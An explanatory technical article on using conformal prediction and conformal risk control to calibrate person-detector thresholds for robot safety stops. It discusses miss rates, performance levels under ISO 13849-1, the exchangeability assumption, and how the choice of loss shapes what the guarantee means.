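# Conformal guarantees on the miss rates of person detectors, and the exchangeability assumption behind them

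## A person detector as part of a machine's safety function

A person detector is a learned model that finds people in a camera image and draws a box around each of them. Machine builders want to use such detectors to protect workers by making a robot slow down or stop when somebody comes near. Occasional needless stops are acceptable, but the detector must rarely miss a person. Conformal prediction and its extension, conformal risk control, are statistical methods that use recorded, labelled images to set the detector's sensitivity so that its expected miss rate stays below a limit the user chooses. This bound holds for any model and any distribution of images, provided that the recorded and future images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

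Suppose a fixed camera above a robot cell monitors an arm that assembles parts. Workers walk in several times an hour to bring material or clear a jam, and the arm must stop whenever one of them enters. *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), covers this arrangement for conventional camera-based protective devices. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and, in its worked example, a response time of 0.3 seconds, in which the worker covers 0.48 metres. For a device that reliably registers only a whole body, it adds 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.25 metres for errors of position and late registration. The edge of the monitored zone then has to be 1.58 metres from the hazard. If the device reacts one second late, the worker walks another 1.6 metres, which is more than the entire margin.

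### Boxes, scores and the threshold

For each image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as person or vehicle, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list is long because it contains weak candidates as well as good ones. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, up to 100 boxes per image.

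Many of these boxes surround the same object. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Sandireddy's two detectors had default overlap limits of 0.7 and 0.6. Non-maximum suppression can delete a real person's box, because two workers standing one behind the other produce heavily overlapping boxes. Some newer detectors can skip this step. The detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), for example, has a second output path trained to give a single box per object.

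To count errors, someone first draws the correct boxes by hand, and a program then matches the detector's boxes to them. *LFA* (2026) matches each detected box to the labelled box of the same class that it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5. A labelled person with no matching box is a miss, or false negative. A kept box that matches no person is a false alarm, or false positive. The 0.5 limit is stricter than it may sound. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side only just passes. A box around only a worker's head and shoulders would probably count as a miss, even though it would have stopped the robot.

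The system discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The same threshold can give different miss rates on different models, so a user who copies one from a manual is guessing at the miss rate. Sandireddy compared two public fire and smoke detectors on the same pictures. With a threshold of 0.5 on the best box in the image, one detector missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. At 0.25, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. To miss no more than 5% of such images, the first detector needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

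False alarms rise steeply as the target tightens. At a 5% target, between 1.2% and 3.0% of Sandireddy's harmless images set off an alarm, depending on the detector and on the rule for combining boxes; at a 1% target, between 6.7% and 21.9% did. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) held the share of missed objects in road scenes to a fifth, but with between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on weather and light. In the robot cell, a camera that takes ten frames a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty frames would stop the arm about every ten seconds if a single frame were enough to stop it. Such frequent needless stops would be a strong motivation to defeat the safety function. The machine-control standard ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any such motivation, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

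A lower threshold also does not fix every miss. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026), on a detector for drones, sorts 15,215 misses by cause. In 67.6% of them, the detector had found the drone but scored it below the threshold. In another 21.7% the box was in the wrong place, in 8.7% non-maximum suppression had removed the box, and in 2.0% no box overlapped the drone at any score. Only the first group is clearly recoverable with a lower threshold. Sandireddy likewise found burning or smoking scenes with no box at all, even at a score of 0.001. Every detector probably misses some objects at any threshold.

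A person detector can have a high miss rate before anyone adjusts its threshold. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested the common detector YOLOv8l on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, with the threshold and the required overlap both set to 0.5. The detector found 64.3% of the people, a miss rate of 35.7% per person. Other authors count misses per image, and the two rates can differ greatly when several people appear in the same image.

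### Why a miss leaves no trace

When the detector returns no box, either the cell is empty or the detector has missed someone, and the robot's controller receives the same empty list in both cases. Taylor and colleagues remark that a miss leaves no trace at run time, and *TRIM* (2026), on monitoring detectors in vehicles, calls the failure "silent" for the same reason. A false alarm, however, stops the arm, and someone checks why. The plant therefore builds up a record of false alarms during normal operation, but has no comparable record of misses until someone is hurt or nearly hurt.

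Conventional safety components are easier in this respect because many of them test themselves. ISO 13849-1 sets minimum shares of dangerous faults that such tests must reveal, from 60% in one of its simpler architectures to 99% in the most demanding one. A relay with welded contacts, for example, fails the next test. A detector that overlooks a crouching worker has no comparable defect, because its camera, cable and processor are all working as designed. Researchers have built monitors to predict misses from the detector's internal signals. The one by Zimmermann and colleagues raised the share of people found from 64.3% to 84.5% on the images it let through, but roughly one person in six or seven was still missed without warning. Finding the miss rate therefore requires measuring it on labelled images.

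### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a task that a machine's control system performs to reduce a particular risk. It covers everything from the triggering event to the safe state, including the sensor, the logic and the parts that cut the power. ISO 13849-1 requires the designer to specify, among other things, the trigger, the required reaction, the permitted response time and how often the demand will arise. For the robot cell, the trigger is a person entering, the reaction is a stop, the response time might be the 0.3 seconds from the example above, and the demand arises several times an hour.

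The designer also has to state how reliable the function must be. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in performance levels (PL) from a to e. According to the accident insurers' research institute, IFA (2017), the required level depends on whether the possible injury is irreversible, whether the worker is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether the worker can still avoid the accident. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, gives thresholds for the last two. Exposure counts as low only if people spend at most a twentieth of the operating time in the zone and enter no more than once in fifteen minutes. Workers are assumed unable to escape a machine part that moves faster than about a metre per second.

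Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition calls this PFH and describes it as an average frequency, with no technical change. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose, and the two scales correspond as follows.

| Performance level | PFH_D, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
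| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Robots that share their space with people commonly need PL d, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026). PL d means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous operation. The older robot standards required it for all safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 standards that replaced them set PL d or SIL 2 as the default for a protective stop, but a designer may depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment, and very weak robots usually need only PL b.

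A performance level requires the hourly figure, but the designer must also address systematic failures, which are built in by a wrong specification or faulty software. Learned models fit this requirement badly, and the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Learned monitors have nevertheless been used on factory floors. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a cell in which a neural network estimates how much of two zones around the robot is occupied. The robot stops if the inner zone is more than 0.1% occupied, and slows to 70% of its speed if only the outer zone is affected. The paper presents the monitor as a research prototype and does not claim that it is certified.

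### From a requirement on the machine to one on the model

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, tried to apply a machine-safety target to a learned detector in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026). Their case resembles the robot cell, except that automated vehicles also carry goods through the hall. The arm must stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes, since a collision between two machines endangers no one. A light barrier cannot distinguish a person from a vehicle, which is the reason to use a learned detector. The project page, Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, describes three zones, in which the arm runs at full speed, slows down for a person, or stops.

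The team's risk assessment produced a requirement on the whole system: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." A miss leads to a collision only if the person is within reach of a moving arm and the miss lasts long enough for the arm to hit them. The team divided the requirement into sub-goals and assigned one to the model, a "sufficiently low" rate of false negatives within the stated operating conditions. They interpreted "sufficiently low" as PL b, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

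On 2,520 test frames with 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897 people, a miss rate of about 25%. The team had filled the test set with hard cases, including people fully covered by clothing or hidden behind boxes, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary operation, but it is still far above 10⁻⁵. To close the gap, they proposed combining consecutive frames. They reasoned that if the detector misses a person in one frame with probability 0.2518, it misses the person in all of *n* frames with probability 0.2518ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻⁵ at *n* = 9.

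The calculation has two weaknesses. First, Kurzidem and colleagues state that the multiplication is valid only if the frames are statistically independent, but one of their examples of a difficult pose is a person bending down to tie a shoe, who will look much the same in nine consecutive frames. Second, the inequality compares the probability of missing a person over nine frames with a rate per hour, without a term for how often per hour a person is present. By the same arithmetic, eleven frames would reach PL d, but it seems doubtful that two extra frames, a fraction of a second of video, would make a machine ten times safer.

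When the parts of a safety function work in a chain, designers add up their probabilities of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D). A protective stop that relies on a PL b detector therefore cannot reach PL d unless something else catches the detector's misses. To catch them, the Fraunhofer team uses three cameras and adds conventional motion detection. But an arm that stopped for all motion would again stop for vehicles. Kurzidem and colleagues call the step from application to model requirements "currently non-trivial", which if anything understates the difficulty.

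### Training, calibration and test images

Conformal methods leave the detector unchanged and adjust its threshold, which requires three separate sets of data. The detector learns from the training set. The threshold is calculated from the calibration set, which consists of labelled images that were not used in training. The test set contains other labelled images and is used to measure how many people the detector misses at that threshold. If the calibration set included training images, the detector would score the people in them too high, and the resulting threshold would be too high for new people and poses. If the same images were used for calibration and testing, the measured miss rate would be lower than the true one.

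Zimmermann and colleagues tuned their monitor's threshold on a tenth of COCO's 64,115 training images with people, which they call a validation set, and held back 2,693 other images for the final test. Sandireddy used 4,306 labelled images that neither detector was trained on. He split them randomly in half 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and counting misses on the other. For the 5% target, the average miss rate was 4.8% to 4.9%.

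Random halves of one pool are exchangeable by construction, so the theory predicts that result. In the robot cell, however, the calibration images come from some weeks before operation starts, and the images on which a worker's safety depends all come afterwards, perhaps under new lamps or with people in winter jackets. The guarantee may therefore not hold in operation. Even if the miss rate stayed at its limit, it would be a share of people or of images, while the target for the stop function is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

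## How conformal risk control sets the threshold

Conformal risk control lowers the detection threshold for the robot cell until the share of people missed in the calibration set, plus a small correction, is within the accepted limit. The correction makes it possible to prove that, for exchangeable images, the expected miss rate on the next image is also within the limit.

### Split conformal prediction

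Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction, the variant that suits large, already trained models. Each of the *n* calibration examples gets a score, which is higher the worse the model's prediction fits the true answer. The user sorts these scores in increasing order and takes the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as a cut-off. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score would not exceed the cut-off. This set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, however bad the model is, because a bad model only makes the set larger.

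Suppose there are 999 calibration frames with one person in each, and the detector puts at least one matching box around every person, however low the box's score. Call the highest score among a person's matching boxes that person's confidence. A threshold then misses exactly the people whose confidence is below it. With a risk limit α of 0.02, the designer ranks the people from most to least confident and sets the threshold at the confidence in position 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. This is the 20th-lowest confidence of the 999, so 19 calibration people fall below the threshold.

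The detector misses a new person if their confidence is among the 20 lowest of all 1,000. Under exchangeability, the new person is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, because the new example "has no special status amongst the calibration data", as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it. The probability of a miss is therefore 20/1,000, or 2%. For any *n* and α that allow a finite cut-off, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the probability of covering the true answer as the position of the cut-off divided by *n* + 1. Because the position is rounded up, this probability is never less than 1 − α.

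The calculation uses no information about the detector's quality or the distribution of its scores. If the detector is poor, the 20th-lowest confidence is very low, and the plant gets more false alarms. Equal scores make the ranks ambiguous, so *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds a little random noise to separate them. A person detector doesn't need the noise if it keeps boxes that score exactly at the threshold, because ties can then only reduce the number of misses.

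Sandireddy cites earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who used conformal prediction to tune robot warning systems to a provable false-negative rate.

### The rule for general losses

Ranking works when each frame is either a hit or a miss, but a frame in which the detector finds three workers out of four is neither. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the hit or miss with a loss. The loss on frame *i* at threshold τ, written Lᵢ(τ), is a number between 0 and some maximum B. If the loss is the share of people missed in the frame, as in the driving experiments of Taylor and colleagues, B is 1. Other losses are possible, and the choice of loss determines what the guarantee means. The method requires that the loss never rise as the threshold falls.

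The rule is to take the highest threshold τ for which

(L₁(τ) + L₂(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The sum contains the losses on the *n* calibration frames and, in place of the unknown loss on the next frame, the worst value it could have. Call the resulting threshold τ̂. The theorem states that the expected loss on the next frame at τ̂ is at most α. (The original paper uses a parameter λ that grows with caution. For a detector, λ is 1 − τ.)

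In the example with 999 frames and one person in each, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, which allows at most 19 calibration misses. Suppose the designer chose three candidate thresholds beforehand.

| Threshold | Calibration misses | (misses + 1) / 1,000 | At most 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 34 | 0.035 | no |
| 0.20 | 22 | 0.023 | no |
| 0.15 | 17 | 0.018 | yes |

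The rule gives a threshold of 0.15. If the designer allowed every value between 0 and 1, the threshold could rise to the 20th-lowest confidence, which is between 0.15 and 0.20, with 19 misses. Split conformal prediction gives that same threshold, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the two methods always agree when the loss is 0 or 1.

The added B makes little difference when the calibration set is large. With 999 frames, the limit is 19 misses with or without it, because 20 misses would exceed 2%. With 100 frames, adding B lowers the limit from two misses to one.

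Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that the designer has to fix α before looking at the calibration results. If the designer calibrates for 2%, finds the false alarms intolerable and moves to 3% on the same frames, α now depends on the calibration data and the theorem no longer applies. Designers will be tempted to do this because they can see the false alarms only once they know the threshold.

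### Why the bound holds

The threshold τ̂ depends on the calibration frames but not on the new frame, so a proof can't simply treat them as interchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use a second threshold in their proof, which can't be computed in practice because it also depends on the new frame's label.

1. Let τ′ be the highest threshold at which the average of all *n* + 1 losses, including the loss on the new frame, is at most α.
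2. The loss on the new frame cannot exceed B. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore also satisfies the condition in step 1, so τ̂ is no higher than τ′.
3. The loss never rises as the threshold is lowered, so the new frame's loss at τ̂ is at most its loss at τ′.
4. Suppose somebody reveals the *n* + 1 loss functions in a shuffled pile, without saying which belongs to the new frame. The pile already determines τ′, because an average does not depend on order. By exchangeability, each function in the pile is equally likely to be the new frame's. The expected loss of the new frame at τ′ is therefore the average over the pile, which is at most α by step 1.
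5. Step 4 holds for every possible pile, so it also holds on average over all of them. Together with step 3, this gives an expected loss at τ̂ of at most α.

Only step 4 uses exchangeability. If the new frame comes from a darker hall than the calibration frames, its loss function is more likely to be one of the high-loss ones in the set, so the plain average no longer gives its expected loss.

The expectation in step 5 averages over calibration sets as well as new frames, so the theorem does not guarantee a miss rate below α for every detector calibrated this way. The theorem also requires that a highest admissible threshold exist, which is the case if the detector keeps boxes that score exactly τ, and that the loss on every frame be at most α at the lowest threshold. The second condition is restrictive for object detectors because a person can have no candidate box at all and so be missed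 even at the lowest threshold.

### How much caution the rule wastes

A rule that always stopped the arm would also keep misses below α, so it matters how far below α the expected loss can fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least α − 2B/(*n* + 1), and that no tighter bound holds for all losses. With 999 frames and α = 0.02, the expected miss rate is between 1.8% and 2%. For losses of 0 or 1, the gap between this bound and α is half as wide.

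The lower bound needs more than exchangeability. The losses must be non-negative, independent and identically distributed, and the probability that a frame's loss jumps exactly at any fixed threshold must be zero. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a similar condition for the corresponding bound in split conformal prediction, which requires continuous scores without ties. Rounding the detector's scores to two decimals violates the condition, and so does considering only three thresholds. The detector may then be more cautious than α requires, which adds false alarms but does not reduce safety.

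In experiments the gap is as small as the theory predicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that outlines polyps in pictures of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, and the lower bound was 9.80%. For a model that lists the kinds of object in everyday photographs, calibrated on 4,000 images, the average was 9.96% and the lower bound 9.95%. Like Sandireddy's random halves, these splits test the mathematics and the code, but they give little evidence of how the method would perform in a factory.

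### Losses that can rise again

Step 3 of the proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. Without this condition, the guarantee can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example with many thresholds, where the loss at each is independently 0 or 1, and nearly always 1. With enough thresholds, one of them will by chance have a low average loss on the calibration frames. The rule selects that threshold, but its loss on the next frame is still nearly always 1.

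Lowering the threshold never increases the share of missed people if the program that counts misses processes boxes from highest score to lowest, as both non-maximum suppression and the matching of boxes to people can. The added boxes come after the existing ones, so a person who already has a match keeps it. Taylor and colleagues note that, with this ordering, running the detector once and filtering the boxes by score afterwards gives the same result as running it at the higher threshold.

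A program that instead assigns each person to the nearest box, by some measure of distance, can violate the requirement that the loss never rise as the threshold falls. A new low-scoring box may be nearer to the person by that measure but cover less of them than the old match did. Andéol and colleagues found this in their own losses. The solution is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one. The replacement never rises as the threshold falls and is never smaller than the original, so the guarantee also holds for the original loss. The resulting threshold is more cautious, and becomes useless if the original loss rises a lot as the threshold falls.

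False alarms can increase as the threshold is lowered, so the rule cannot limit both false alarms and misses with the same threshold. Andéol and colleagues report that attempts to bound the detector's precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, generally failed for this reason. Taylor and colleagues instead let the user state how many false alarms are acceptable per avoided miss. If the answer is ten, their system keeps every box with an estimated probability of at least 1/11 of being a real object. The share of missed objects never rises as this number grows, so they plan to use the conformal rule to calibrate this number, then adopt the user's value or the calibrated one, whichever is more cautious. They have not yet tested this combination.

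Weaker guarantees exist for losses that cannot be made monotone, meaning that they only move one way as the threshold changes. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits the original proof into two parts. Exchangeability controls the expected loss for any procedure whose choice of threshold is stable, meaning that the average loss hardly changes when one frame is added to or removed from the calibration set. A monotone loss ensures this stability, but other losses can be stable too. For arbitrary bounded losses and a finite list of thresholds, Angelopoulos proves a bound that exceeds α by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. With 1,000 independent frames and 101 thresholds, the excess is about 0.075, nearly four times a limit of 0.02. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, obtain an excess of similar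 order, √(log *m* / *n*) for *m* thresholds. For safety work, it seems much better to choose a loss that does not add this excess.

### The smallest limit a calibration set can support

Even if the detector misses nobody in the calibration set, the left side of the rule is B/(*n* + 1), so the rule cannot meet a risk limit below this value. A miss rate limit of 2% needs at least 49 calibration frames, and with exactly 49 the detector cannot miss anyone in them. A limit of one in a thousand needs at least 999 frames, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ needs at least 999,999.

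Those 999,999 frames must all contain people, and labelling them at ten seconds a frame would take about 2,800 hours. The bigger problem is probably that the detector must also find every person in all of the frames at some threshold. If it misses one person in 100,000 even at its lowest threshold, we should expect about ten misses in a million frames, and the calibration will almost certainly fail. More frames would not help, because the detector's miss rate is above the limit.

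In ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee still holds when the error limit is too small for the sample, because the method then returns every possible answer. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this problem when a regulator demands very high reliability from a small sample. The cut-off becomes infinite, and the resulting set certainly contains the truth but is "of no practical utility".

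Lowering a detector's threshold cannot guarantee that it finds every person, because even the lowest threshold returns only the boxes the model has proposed, far fewer than all the boxes that could be drawn. The equivalent of a prediction set containing every answer would be an alarm on every frame, which would keep the arm from ever moving.

### People with no candidate box

If the model proposes no matching box for a worker at any score, no threshold can recover that worker. Taylor and colleagues kept all boxes with a score of at least 0.001 and still found no match for 11% to 18% of the objects, depending on the conditions. Their limit of 20% was therefore attainable, but no threshold can meet a limit below the share of objects without a matching box. Road scenes contain many small and distant objects, so a camera a few metres above a robot cell should leave a smaller share unmatched,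 but how much smaller has to be measured.

Suppose that 25 of the 999 calibration people have no matching box. The lowest value the rule can reach is then 26/1,000, which is above 0.02, so no threshold qualifies. By convention, the algorithm then returns the most cautious setting, which is the lowest threshold. At that threshold, the detector misses about 2.5% of people, above the 2% limit, and also raises many false alarms. A calibration program that follows this convention outputs a number even when no threshold qualifies, so somebody has to check whether the rule was met.

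If only 1% of people have no box and the limit α is 2%, the theorem still does not strictly apply. It requires a loss of at most α on every frame at the lowest threshold, and a frame with an undetectable person has a loss of 1. The practical effect is small, because the proof fails only when more than 20 of the 1,000 people, counting the new one, have no box. With independent frames, this happens in fewer than two draws in a thousand, and even then the average loss is only slightly above the limit. The unmet requirement matters when the share of undetectable people comes close to α, which is bound to happen as designers ask for stricter limits.

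To reduce that share, the designer has to change something other than the threshold, for example by retraining the model, adding a second camera or loosening non-maximum suppression. Part of the share may also be an artefact of how matches are counted, since a box around only a worker's head and shoulders may not qualify.

### Setting the threshold first and the box margins second

Finding a worker is sometimes not enough. If the controller calculates the distance between arm and worker from the edge of the box, a hand outside the box is closer to the arm than the controller assumes. The method of Andéol and colleagues, sequential conformal risk control, therefore calibrates two things in turn. It first sets the confidence threshold and then a margin by which to enlarge every box that remains. The margin is either a fixed number of pixels on each side or a proportion of the box's width and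 height. (In parallel with the margin, the method also calibrates a set of possible classes for each object, which works in the same way.)

Each step has its own loss. In the first, one of the losses that Andéol and colleagues use is the shortfall in the number of boxes. If an image shows four people and three boxes remain, the loss is a quarter wherever the boxes are, so a box around a trolley counts as much as one around a worker. The loss in the second step takes location into account. It may be the share of people whose labelled box is not completely inside the enlarged box matched to them. This loss depends on both settings, since a lower threshold leaves more boxes and a wider margin makes each of them cover more.

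Using the same calibration frames for both steps creates a difficulty. Splitting the frames into two sets, one for each step, would avoid it, but labelled frames are expensive. Andéol and colleagues instead calculate two versions of the threshold.

The reason lies in the proof, which again compares the real threshold and margin with ideal ones that also depend on the new frame. The ideal margin is calculated at the ideal threshold, τ′. The detector in operation must be at least as cautious as the ideal one, so its threshold must be no higher than τ′. The ordinary rule supplies such a threshold, τ̂, by assuming the worst loss, B, for the new frame.

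However, the margin may be too narrow if it is calculated at τ̂. Because τ̂ may be lower than τ′, it may leave more boxes on the calibration frames, which makes people look better covered than they are at τ′. The calculation needs a threshold no lower than τ′. Replacing B in the rule with 0, the lowest possible loss on the new frame, gives such a threshold, τ″, so τ̂ ≤ τ′ ≤ τ″. The margin calculated at τ″ is at least as wide as the ideal one, and the detector runs with this margin and the threshold τ̂. Its loss on the new frame is therefore no greater than with the ideal margin and threshold. The symmetry argument of step 4 bounds the expected loss of that ideal pair, so the same bound holds for the detector.

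The second estimate is close to the first. With 999 frames, one person in each and a limit of 0.02, τ̂ allows 19 misses and τ″ allows 20, so the two thresholds are neighbouring values in the list of 999 confidences. When the full method sets the threshold, it also checks that the widest possible margin would bring the second loss within the first limit, and lowers the threshold further if not. The second step has a solution only if its limit exceeds the first by at least B/(*n* + 1), so the second limit in the example must be at least 0.021.

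Andéol and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO photographs, half for calibration and half for testing, with limits of 2% for the first step and 5% for the second. Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the configurations with the detector YOLOv8x and the original code. The first step gave almost the same results, but the margins differed. In one configuration, 11.5 boxes per image remained after the first step, against 11.7 in the original. The enlarged boxes in that configuration were on average 1.3 times as wide and high as the detector's own, against 3.9 times in the original.

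Taylor and colleagues traced the difference to a probable fault in the original software, which misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. When they processed eight images at a time in another configuration, the enlargement rose from 1.2 to 4.7, close to the published 4.5. The original paper still reported second-step losses of 4.9% in both configurations, within the limit. If the diagnosis is right, the calibration compensated for a serious software error by making the boxes about four times as large. The guarantee holds for any model, even a faulty one, so a measured loss within the limit is no evidence that the detector works properly.

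The margins can enlarge a detected worker's box enough to cover a colleague the detector missed. If the missed worker is alone in the image, however, there is no box to enlarge. Andéol and colleagues assign such an image the maximum loss B, and their theorem assumes that after non-maximum suppression every image with people in it has at least one box. An earlier study of railway signals, which Taylor and colleagues describe, kept the threshold fixed at 0.3 and calibrated only the margins. For two of its three detectors, no margin was wide enough to meet the limit.

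## Which misses the guarantee counts

Conformal risk control keeps an expected loss at or below α, and the designer chooses the loss. If α is 2%, the guarantee may be that the detector misses at most 2% of workers, or that it misses someone in at most 2% of the frames that contain people. It may also be only that at least 98% of the workers the detector finds lie completely inside their boxes, which could be true even if it misses half of all workers.

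### Seven ways to score a frame

In the list below, a match again requires an overlap of at least 0.5, and no box can match two people.

- Uncovered detections: the share of matched people whose labelled box is not completely inside the detector's box. People without a match do not enter the calculation.
- Box shortfall: the number of boxes too few, divided by the number of people, wherever the boxes are.
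- Missed share per frame: the share of people in a frame who have no match, averaged over frames.
- Missed share per person: all people without a match divided by all people, whichever frames they are in.
- Uncovered area: the share of a person's labelled box that lies outside every kept box, averaged over the people in the frame.
- Anyone missed: 1 if at least one person in the frame has no match, otherwise 0.
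- Silent frame: 1 if the frame contains people but no kept person box at all, otherwise 0.

Suppose the camera above the robot cell records four frames. In the first, the detector draws good boxes around three of four workers and none around the fourth. In the second, a pallet hides a worker from the chest down. The label covers the whole body, but the detector's box covers only the top 40% of it. In the third, two workers stand side by side with a gap between them, and the detector draws one box around both. Each fills less than half of this box, so neither has a match. The fourth frame is empty.

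| Loss | One of four without a box | Half-hidden worker | One box around two people | Empty frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered detections | 0 | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| Box shortfall | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Missed share per frame | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed share per person | 1 of 4 people | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | adds nobody |
| Uncovered area | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone missed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
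| Silent frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arm that stops for any person box in the image would stop in all of the first three frames, so the silent-frame loss describes it best. Sandireddy scored the fire and smoke alarms the same way. The two detectors reached a mean average precision, the usual measure of box accuracy, of only about 0.75 out of 1, but they gave an image with fire or smoke a higher alarm score than a harmless one in at least 99% of random pairs. A misplaced box or a second flame without a box lowers the mean average precision but doesn't stop the alarm from sounding.

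The silent-frame loss is too lenient for a cell with several zones. If the detector finds a worker in the outer zone but misses another beside the arm, the arm only slows down when it should stop, and the loss doesn't count this miss. The designer of such a cell needs the anyone-missed loss.

In a frame with people, the silent-frame loss is never larger than the missed share, and the missed share is never larger than the anyone-missed loss. A threshold that keeps the anyone-missed loss below 2% therefore keeps the other two below 2% as well. Limiting the missed share to 2% doesn't do the same for the anyone-missed loss. If up to four people appear in a frame, the detector could still overlook somebody in up to 8% of frames. None of the seven losses distinguishes a worker missed in a single frame from one missed from entry to exit, although the difference matters for the number of dangerous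 failures per hour.

### Guarantees about people already found

Much of the early work on conformal object detection bounds only the first loss in the list. For *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), Andéol, Fel and colleagues collected 1,395 images from videos of 25 French railway lines. They used 700 of them to calculate margins around the detector's boxes and 395 to test the result. Without margins, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay completely inside their boxes. With margins calibrated for 90%, the figure rose to 92.1% when the margins were a fixed number of pixels and 89.4% when they were proportional to the box size. Both figures exclude signals that the detector missed, as the paper acknowledges.

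The same limit applies to the method in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024). The first step gives each detected object a set of possible classes, which contains the true class with 99% probability. The second step puts an interval around each edge of the box, wide enough for every class in the set, so that the true box lies within the intervals with about 90% probability even if the detector mistook a bus for a truck. The tests used everyday photographs and two sets of street scenes. On the photographs, with the true class given, the simplest version covered 88% to 89% of boxes, depending on the detector. Two popular methods without a conformal guarantee covered 21% and 8%.

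These are large improvements, but they concern the position of boxes the detector has already drawn. Timans and colleagues write that the guarantee does not account for undetected objects. The detector that Zimmermann and colleagues tested found 64.3% of people. If calibrated intervals then covered 90% of those, 58% of all the people would be both found and correctly enclosed. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise provides intervals and class sets for detected objects.

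A second railway study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), shows how much this choice of loss can matter. It compared both kinds of guarantee on 3,414 images from 41 videos. When only detected signals counted, the detector YOLOv5m, retrained on some of the railway images, needed the smallest enlargement of its boxes, by a factor of 1.33 in width and height. When every signal in the image had to be covered, it needed a factor of about 13, while the other two detectors that could meet the limit needed between 2.5 and 3.4. YOLOv5m drew few but accurate boxes, which is an advantage if missed signals don't count. But if missed signals must be covered and the threshold is fixed, the only way to cover one is to stretch another signal's box until it reaches that far.

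As the last section described, margins alone could not bring two of the original detectors within the 10% limit. Retraining them on 1,414 of the railway images made the limit attainable, with measured losses of 10% and 12%. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) later applied the sequential method, which also calibrates the threshold, to railway signals.

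### Enough boxes, or enough of each person

The COCO benchmark of Andéol and colleagues accounts for missed objects, though the first of its two steps only counts boxes. Besides the box shortfall, they tested a stricter loss, which is 1 whenever an image has too few boxes. With a 2% limit on the loss, the detector DETR kept an average of 18.9 boxes per photograph under the shortfall loss and 26.4 under the strict one, and the measured losses were 1.8% and 1.9%.

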